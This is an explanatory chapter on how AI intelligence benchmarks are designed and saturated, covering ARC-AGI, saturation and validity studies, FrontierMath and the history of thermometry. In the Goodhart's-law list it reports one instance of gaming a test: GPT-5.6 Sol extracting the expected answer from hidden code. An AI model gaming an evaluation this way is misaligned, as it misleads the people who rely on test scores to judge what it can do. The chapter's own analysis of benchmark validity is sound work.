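The Winograd schemas came without a definition of common sense, but François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence before building a test for it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) criticizes the Turing test for relying on judges who have no clear definition themselves. He proposes that a system is more intelligent the more efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. He published a benchmark with this definition, now called ARC-AGI-1, which has had two successors. The three benchmarks are probably the best example in AI of tests designed from an explicit definition, so their results show how far such a definition helps.

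### Skill and learning

Chollet argues that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can make a system as good as they like at a fixed task, so its score is poor evidence of how it would cope with a different one. Suppose two programs end up equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 practice games and the other after 5 million. They would score the same on a test of how well they play, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is far more intelligent, unless its programmers had already written most of the winning strategy into it.

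*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the definition as the speed at which a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed to acquire them. Chollet's formal version uses the mathematics of program length, as Legg and Hutter's formula does, and also accounts for how much the new tasks differ from familiar ones. He counts only tasks within human experience, whereas Legg and Hutter try to cover every possible environment. This restriction is a choice of task distribution, though a fairly natural one.

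The tasks in such a test must be new to the system's developers as well as to the system. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. Its author had worked out how to solve them and coded the method, so Chollet credits the author. For the same reason, Chollet would leave out abilities that people acquire through long experience, such as reading and writing, which make up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score.

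*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. By Chollet's definition, a retired doctor who knows a great deal but now learns slowly isn't very intelligent, yet many people would trust her diagnosis over a quick-witted student's. Likewise, an AI system that needed enormous amounts of training could rank low even if it then did most office work well.

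### From grids to games

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the input grid in each pair into the output grid. In an invented example, the first input has a red block of six cells, a blue block of three and a single green cell on a black background. The output keeps only the red block. In the second pair, the largest block is yellow, and only the yellow block remains. The test-taker then gets a new grid, with a blue block of eight cells and a red block of four, and has to draw the output. The second pair rules out "keep whatever is red" but fits "keep the largest block", so the answer is the blue block alone.

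Solving the puzzle takes no vocabulary or schooling, but it requires seeing a patch of touching cells as one object. Chollet designed the puzzles to rely only on assumptions of this kind, about objects and simple geometry. Psychologists call these assumptions *core knowledge* and regard them as innate or nearly so. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to others should not help.

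This worked for several years. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that 913 teams entered the first competition, in 2020, and the winner solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations. Language models grew far larger over the next four years, but their scores barely improved. In 2024 a competition entry reached 53.5% by adjusting a model's weights on each new puzzle's examples, and OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, did well soon afterwards. In 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

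ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle. People need about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 for a puzzle from the first version. The best systems solved about 3% in May 2025, and the winner of the 2025 competition solved 24%. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the winning entry in the 2026 competition, by Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25% of the private puzzles, and three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

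ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or even the aim, so the player has to discover them by playing. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers also checked that the games differed, treating two as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

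| Version | Task | Human reference | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find one rule from a few pairs of grids | About 30 seconds a puzzle | About 20% (2020) | 98% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Find several combined rules | About 300 seconds a puzzle | About 3% (May 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026, reported by OpenAI) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Explore a game without instructions | At least two of ten new players finish each game | 0.5% (at release) | 62.7% or 99.9%, by harness (September 2026) |

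### Counting moves

The definition concerns efficiency, but the first two versions scored only correct answers. A system that had practised on a million similar puzzles got the same credit as one that had never seen any. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the definition by counting how many actions a player needs. The score for one level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it gets 25% for the level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. The square penalises systems that try everything until something works. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result, although the paper is inconsistent about its effect: the text caps a level at 115%, while the formula, which squares the limit, allows about 132%.

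Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose people need 10 actions for each level, and an AI needs 10, 10, 20 and 20 for the first four and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 100%, 100%, 25%, 25% and 0, and its game score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1) / 15, or about 32%. It would have scored 80% on a test that only counted completed levels. No game can score above 100%, and the final result is the average over all games.

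Only moves in the game count as actions. The AI can think or calculate for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

The human baseline has already changed once. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original version, which used the second-best of ten players and gave no extra credit for beating that player. The paper's April revision uses a player near the middle of those who finished the level. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% in March and 0.50% in April, and the easier baseline probably explains at least some of the increase.

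When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that for each game, at least two of ten members of the public finished every level on their first try. Games that fewer people finished went back to their developers, so the 100% follows from how the designers chose the games. OpenAI estimated from the records of play that the average tester would have scored only 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones ARC Prize uses for official scores. With that estimate in place of 100%, the March comparison is still very lopsided, at 48% against less than 1%.

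### Why the first two versions gave way

The designers give two explanations for why models came to score well on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, with opposite implications for what the scores mean. First, they think reasoning models acquired some real ability to handle unfamiliar problems. The main evidence is that scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely rose while models only grew larger, then jumped when models began to reason before answering, and the same kind of model soon became much more useful for programming. Cronbach and Meehl asked for this sort of evidence, in which a test result fits with changes outside the test, but here it comes from the people who run the benchmark.

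They also think models found a shortcut. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the style of ARC, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, almost any new one will resemble something the model has practised. Keeping the private puzzles secret doesn't help much if the public ones are similar enough to practise on.

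ARC Prize's most specific evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. ARC-AGI files represent colours as numbers, and the instructions given to the model mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. Yet the model's written reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. It must have learned the code in training. ARC Prize concludes that ARC data was well represented in the model, but acknowledges that the overlap may have been accidental. The public puzzles and discussions of them are all over the web, so Google could have included them in the training data without intending to. The example also doesn't show how many points this exposure added to the model's score.

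Small specialised programs provide better evidence that a high score doesn't require general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained only on ARC puzzles. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles after roughly four hours on one chip, and it can't do anything else. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a small fraction of a cent per puzzle.

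Neither result contradicts Chollet. He would say that the Cognizant team supplied much of the intelligence by designing a model around the structure of the grids. But then nobody can interpret an ARC score without knowing how the system achieved it, and companies rarely disclose what their models were trained on. ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to reduce this problem by releasing only 25 games and keeping private another 110 whose rules overlap little with those of the public ones.

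### OpenAI's complaint about the harness

Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both below 1%. ARC Prize analyzed 160 games played by the two models and attributed their low scores to three recurring kinds of reasoning error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered another explanation, which was that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 40 screens, while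 some games run to hundreds of moves.

OpenAI changed two settings. GPT-5.6 Sol now kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record grew too long, the software replaced it with a summary, a step called *compaction*. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. Since the model was the same, its score under the official harness had clearly understated what it could do. OpenAI sells access to these settings, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the comparison is simple enough to be convincing. It doesn't show how many of GPT-5.5's errors had the same cause.

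ARC Prize kept the harness simple partly because, if every company brings its own software, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from the engineering around it. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when it used a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around a few public games. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had supplied a strategy that worked for some games, and the model hadn't become any better at learning new ones. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface, without outside help.

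The Duke example is a good reason to exclude software written for these games, but a weaker reason to exclude OpenAI's settings, which contain no advice about the games and which the company uses in its ordinary products. The human players remembered their thinking from one move to the next, so we don't know how well people would do if they had to start each move with only their notes, as the models did.

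### Two scores for Astra

By the time Astra came out in September, ARC Prize had decided to publish both kinds of result. Its *Standard* harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs for six reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
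|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter on the lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard harness on the highest. Keeping its earlier reasoning evidently helped more than thinking longer about each move. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, and it is a reason not to read much into small differences. The 99.9% is the highest of six results, the lowest of which is 96.7%.

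OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026), but ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the fair comparison between companies. In later results, the choice of score affects the ranking and even whether the benchmark is saturated. These figures come from Faisal's report on the foundation's December results, except the original Astra's.

| System | Standard | Provider Adapter |
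|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

Systems using the adapters saturated ARC-AGI-3 within nine months of its release. With the Standard harness, the best systems' scores still differ by more than 30 points, and an Anthropic model leads.

Neither column gives the score of the model alone. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so it can't play unless software sends it the current screen and decides what else to send. Even the Standard harness, which is identical for every model, may put some models at a greater disadvantage than others. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing that reasoning may lower their scores more than it lowers the scores of a rival trained to work from notes.

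The Provider Adapter is relevant to customers who will use Astra through OpenAI's own service, because it is close to what they are buying. The Standard harness is better suited to comparing companies if the question is how well their models work from their own notes. A verdict on AGI depends on whether the system includes its memory software, which ARC Prize's definition doesn't specify. People depend on memory too, so excluding it from the machine seems hard to justify in a comparison with humans. The choice may not matter if the standard is the average tester, because even Astra's lower score, on the harder private games, is above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for people on the public games.

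### Fewer moves than people

The designers had expected efficiency to separate humans from machines, because they thought even an AI that finished a game would need far more exploration than a person. This was wrong for Astra. At the maximum setting, with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as close to binary: once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

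Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, in which an entry such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the player's position, load and direction. In another trial, in which it could run code, it wrote a small program to find routes through a maze, then others to fight guards and predict the paths of patrols. ARC Prize keeps this trial apart from the main results because the human players had no such tools.

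A system can use fewer moves than people and still cost far more. The $18,817 run covered 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before small bonuses. ARC Prize calculates that the electricity equivalent of a brain's energy would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. The designers combined time, computing power and risk into a single count of actions, a choice they describe as opinionated. Majumdar's argument about budgets applies here, because whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" depends on which resource has to be scarce.

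The count also starts only when the game does, so the score ignores what a system knew or had practised beforehand, which Chollet's definition takes into account. A model that had trained on a million similar games would start at zero, just like a person who had played a few dozen. ARC Prize tries to discount systems that have had special preparation, but it can't inspect a company's training data. In the 2026 competition, where teams build systems for the contest, the winner scored 72.56% on a private set of games, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the Standard harness. The games and conditions differed, but the result suggests that special preparation can raise a score about as much as being one of the best general models in the world.

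A model can also improve to a perfect score while getting worse at other things. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports users' complaints about the first model to reach 100%. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, found it clever but thought it "took steps back on many forms of usefulness" and mostly kept using an Anthropic model. These are impressions, and the benchmark was not meant to measure usefulness, but they do count against treating the last few points on the benchmark as progress towards general ability.

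### Moving the goalposts

Each time AI systems have mastered a version of ARC-AGI, a harder one has been available. Critics of AI sceptics call this pattern the *AI effect*. Whenever a computer does something that seemed to require intelligence, people decide that it didn't require it after all. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that when someone made a computer play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied, "that's not thinking".

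In 2019, Chollet answered the charge that people change the standard for intelligence once a machine meets it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and we can reasonably infer that she could learn many other things. A chess program may owe its skill to programmers who worked out how to play, in which case the intelligence was theirs. Someone who has always used "intelligence" to mean the ability to learn can therefore deny that the program is intelligent without changing the standard. This is a good reason to discount success at chess, but a weaker reason to discount success on ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's colleagues built to measure learning.

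The record mostly supports the designers. They define AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is consistent with Chollet's position in 2019. They tried out early ARC-AGI-3 games in the summer of 2025, and at the end of that year ARC Prize wrote that ARC-AGI-2 "remains undefeated", so they did not create the third version because AI systems had beaten the second. When they released ARC-AGI-3, they also said that saturating it would not prove AGI. The timing of ARC-AGI-2 looks more suspicious, since it appeared three months after o3's high score on the first version, but designing the puzzles and testing them on more than 400 people must have taken longer than that.

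Their public statements were not always so careful. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, the foundation said in spring 2026 that ARC-AGI-3 would provide that warning. Chollet more cautiously told Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. Scores rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in less than six months. In September, an ARC Prize post that Chollet reviewed before publication called Astra a "step-function change" in ability but did not call it AGI. The post is consistent with what Chollet had told Fast Company but, if Semafor reported the foundation's claim fairly, not with the promise of a warning.

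The designers say the series measures a "residual gap" between AI and people, which they call a moving target by definition. This is a reasonable research programme, because researchers can't learn what to work on next from a test that every system passes. But it makes the tests one-sided as evidence about AGI. The definition requires a system to be able to learn *any* skill a human can, so one skill that people learn easily and the system can't is enough to refute a claim of AGI, while no number of passes can establish it. Critics who say that ARC Prize will never concede that a system is AGI have a point, in that the foundation hasn't said how long its designers would have to search for a gap without finding one before it did so.

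ARC-AGI-4 will show whether the series still uses the same definition. Faisal reports that it is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will cover the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. The first three versions contain only tasks that ordinary people can do without training. Most people rarely invent anything of note, so the human baseline will be harder to set. If members of the public can do the new tasks and the best AI systems can't, ARC-AGI-4 will have found another gap of the kind the series was built to detect. If only unusually inventive people can do them, a system could fail and still match most humans at acquiring any skill. The phrase "any skill a human can" would then set a higher standard than before.

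## Saturation measured across sixty benchmarks

AI systems have saturated all three ARC-AGI benchmarks, at least when they play the third with adapters that preserve a model's memory. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated. That count depends on where they set the threshold for saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 benchmarks cited in 61 reports that major developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and reasonably current results. They then added some from widely cited papers and others to fill gaps, such as tests in languages other than English. The final set includes SWE-bench, WinoGrande and FrontierMath. Because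 they favoured popular tests, "nearly half" is not an estimate for AI benchmarks in general.

### The gap between first and fifth place

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from *stagnation*. In both, the top models' scores are too close to separate reliably, but in stagnation they remain well below the highest score anyone can expect. Five models stuck at about 40% on a test of legal reasoning would be stagnating, and a better training method might spread their scores out again.

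To measure saturation, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly how much it would vary by chance if the models had faced a different sample of questions. They estimate it as

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m )

where m is the effective number of questions. If the gap is small compared with chance variation, R is close to 0 and the index S is close to 1. An index of at least 0.9 counts as "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as "high", 0.3 to 0.7 as "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 as "low" and anything less as "very low".

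Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 0.92 and the fifth-best scores 0.90. By default, Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of questions, here about 32. The standard error is then 0.072, R is 0.28 and the index is about 0.93, or "very high". The usual statistical formula would count all 1,000 questions, giving a standard error of 0.013, an R of 1.56 and an index of about 0.09, or "low".

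They chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full number, the largest tests would have such small standard errors that almost any gap would look meaningful. But when they switched to the full number, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated. Using the full number can only lower the index, so it would classify no more benchmarks as saturated than they did, and probably far fewer.

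Akhtar and colleagues published the figures behind five of their results, which makes it possible to recalculate the index with every question counted.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index, default | Index, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99, very high | 0.70, high |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92, very high | 0.14, low |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77, high | Below 0.001, very low |
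| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55, moderate | Below 0.001, very low |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22, low | Below 0.001, very low |

They write that most benchmarks that changed category moved only to a neighbouring one, but three of these five move further.

Neither version of the index accounts for all the models answering the same questions. Suppose the models with 92% and 90% disagree on only 30 of the 1,000 questions, and the higher-scoring model is right on 25 of those. Equally good models would rarely split that unevenly by chance, so this would be strong evidence that one is better. If they disagreed on 130 questions and split them 75 to 55, the evidence would be weak. A leaderboard would show the same totals in both cases, and Akhtar and colleagues had mostly totals to work with.

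LiveBench has the highest index of the five, but its top models score only about 79%, so Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnated. The index can't separate stagnation from saturation because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, which puts the best model at the ceiling on every test. Their total may therefore include tests on which models are stuck as well as tests they have mastered.

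### Which benchmarks saturate

By the default index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. When Akhtar and colleagues analysed several possible causes together, a benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently.

The effect of test size is partly built into the formula. With scores of 0.92 and 0.90, the default index is 0.98 for a test of 100 questions and 0.78 for a test of 10,000. Longer tests measure small differences more precisely, so designers have good reason to use them, but the effect of size doesn't show that models take longer to master long tests.

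The effect of age is modest. Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant on its own. They suspect that developers fit their models more closely to a test the longer it stays the same. They can't establish this from their data, because older benchmarks also differ from newer ones in other ways. For example, 40 of the 60 had documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, and these were on average 20 months older than the rest.

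Age also explained some apparent advantages. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. After accounting for age, neither a benchmark's citation count nor its answer format (multiple choice or written) made a clear difference. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation somewhat better than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues' examples included ARC-AGI, which has since become saturated.

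Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping test questions private prevents saturation. That would be surprising if leaked questions were the main cause, but only four of the benchmarks were private. If privacy halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, the expected number of saturated private benchmarks would fall only from two to one, and luck could easily hide that difference. The evidence supports their advice not to rely on privacy alone better than it supports their rejection of the idea that privacy helps.

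### How scores rise without the ability

*Contamination* occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Akhtar and colleagues cite an analysis which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. In other work they cite, GPT-4 and Claude could fill in missing parts of test questions unusually often. Neither finding shows how much the exposure raised scores, because a model can be exposed to a question without memorizing the answer, or memorize an answer it could have worked out anyway.

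Scores can also become misleading without any leak. *Goodhart's law*, which comes from economic policy, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, apply to AI tests a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways this can happen:

- *Regressional*: a score is partly luck, so whoever picks the top scorer tends to pick a lucky one. If ten models would each get 90% of all possible questions right, the best of them will typically score about 91.5% on a test of 1,000.
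- *Extremal*: a score may track ability among ordinary models but stop doing so among those with extreme scores.
- *Causal*: raising the score may leave the ability unchanged, as when a pupil memorises the word list for a vocabulary test but reads no better.
- *Adversarial*: someone who knows the scoring rule exploits it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted the expected answer from hidden code.

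Ulurmak and Kurban warn that one cannot tell from a suspicious score alone which of these has happened. Calling a case causal, for example, would require evidence that training raised the score without changing the ability. Cronbach and Meehl's point about coaching suggests checking work outside the test, where a real gain should also appear.

Shortcuts also make scores less accurate. Akhtar and colleagues cite a study in which models picked the right option in some multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. A model can do this if the wrong options are less plausible or differ in style, and its score then partly reflects flaws in the options.

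Faulty items can raise or lower scores, as they did in the SWE-bench tests. Caban cites a review of ten benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven and flawed scoring in seven. In some cases, AI judges had made arithmetic mistakes.

Akhtar and colleagues don't regard saturation as a fault in itself. If a test is valid and models reach its ceiling, they have learned to do what it measures, as their developers intended. Saturation alone therefore doesn't show that a benchmark is broken, but interpreting a saturated score requires separate evidence that the test is valid.

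### What 445 papers offered as evidence

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark designers supply such evidence. They searched more than 46,000 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and found 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. For each paper, 29 experts recorded how the designers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks, scored answers and justified their conclusions.

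| What the paper did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presented some evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the definitions in the papers, 47.8% were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness", so only about two fifths of all the papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The shortage of statistical tests matters for saturation because, without an estimate of chance variation, nobody can tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

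The percentages are approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people independently coded a sample of 46, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The standard for "some evidence" was fairly lenient, since an argument that the design reflected what users wanted could count. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, which may be better or worse.

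Bean and colleagues examine one popular benchmark, *GSM8K*, in detail. It consists of school mathematics word problems, and its designers said it was useful for probing informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they cite a check in which models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that contamination had raised their scores. They are less sure what the benchmark shows about "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and nobody had measured how much each contributes. A model with a perfect score might therefore have mastered school word problems but not reasoning.

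The two studies support different parts of the claim that models often pass tests before anyone agrees what passing shows. Akhtar and colleagues show that many popular tests can no longer distinguish the best models from one another, and Bean and colleagues show that many designers never settled what their tests measure. Neither study shows that the saturated benchmarks are the ones with contested definitions. To find out, someone would have to record both properties for the same benchmarks.

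### From 5% to 97.6% in research mathematics

Mathematics should be an easier case, because mathematicians mostly agree on whether an answer is right. FrontierMath consists of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, which keeps most of them unpublished. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The hardest tier, Tier 4, is meant to be research-level mathematics. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model scored about 5% on Tier 4 when the tier came out in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

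Epoch AI had to correct the benchmark between those two scores. In May 2026 it announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. The corrected version appeared in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42% for FrontierMath as a whole. Of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, the corrections raised all models' scores and left their ranking broadly the same.

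The errors can't explain most of the rise. A score of 5% on the original test is two or three problems out of 50, so the best model of July 2025 had solved at most about a tenth of the 31 problems Epoch found no fault in. AI systems became far better at such problems within 14 months. It is less clear how much we can infer from this about mathematical research, where nobody has the answer yet. OpenAI's support for the FrontierMath project is another reason to look for different evidence.

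### Problems nobody had solved

Such evidence appeared the same month in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which tested five models on questions posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for the many problems he left to others. Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online catalogue of these problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 still open. He picked those he found most interesting and difficult, and included only conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

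A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in *Lean*, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the model. A mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs. For the Erdős benchmark, Bloom reviewed every statement that an AI system had translated into Lean.

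Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra resolved 2 of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable resolved none.

The budget affected the score. Astra also disproved a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought that the largest number in such a set of n numbers had to be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and Astra proved that no fixed fraction works. That run cost $405, so it did not count towards the score. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, Astra raised its total to five conjectures. All attempts together cost more than $220,000. Astra solved two of the five in only one of three tries, so a single attempt per problem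 can easily miss a problem the model can solve.

Astra's scores of 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems can both be accurate, because the tests differ in several ways. Tier 4 problems have known answers, and a model only has to submit the answer. For the Erdős problems it has to write a complete formal proof, which can be much more work than finding the argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Astra may therefore have failed some problems because it couldn't formalise the proof or ran out of budget.

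Bloom's selection also made a low score likely. People had been trying AI systems on Erdős problems for more than a year, and he chose only from those still unsolved in August 2026. This excluded the problems AI had already solved, including three to five that he estimates were of similar importance. A score of 3% is therefore the share of the remaining important problems that one model solved at a given price, not the share of all important Erdős problems that AI can solve. Epoch described breakthroughs of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon".

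Adamczewski and Bloom add that the benchmark tests only the ability to solve problems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. A system could resolve all 68 conjectures and still be poor at choosing questions worth asking, which many mathematicians would count as part of research.

Within two months the 3% no longer reflected what AI systems could do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch doesn't count outside solutions towards any model's score because it did not run those attempts under its own rules and budget. Adamczewski and Bloom had complained more generally that companies announce their AI systems' successes in mathematics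 but not their failures, so nobody can work out a success rate.

The published proofs will also contaminate the benchmark once they enter training data. Epoch can drop solved problems and compare all models on the rest, leaving 51 if it drops all 17. But the problems solved first are probably easier, so a score of 3% on the remaining 51 could require more mathematical ability than 3% on the original 68.

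## Temperature: a quantity measured before it was understood

Epoch's Erdős benchmark changes as AI systems solve its problems, and the designers of many other tests never settled what they were measuring. The history of temperature is the best reason to think that useful measurement is possible anyway. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists built good thermometers long before anyone had a sound theory of what a thermometer measures. Many of them still believed that heat was an invisible fluid. Their success suggests that AI researchers might also build a reliable scale first and find out later what it measures.

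### Something that stays the same

A simple thermometer is a narrow tube of liquid that expands as it warms. To compare two thermometers, makers need *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book, lists early proposals, including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the greatest heat of summer. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman still kept his own standards.

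Boiling water was a better choice, but the temperature at which it boiled turned out to vary. According to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, even the best thermometers of the eighteenth century disagreed by several degrees Fahrenheit about the boiling point. Differences in air pressure explained part of this. The Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc suspected that dissolved air mattered too, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove it. At normal pressure, his water reached 112.2°C before it boiled. By 1869 another experimenter had heated liquid water to 200°C.

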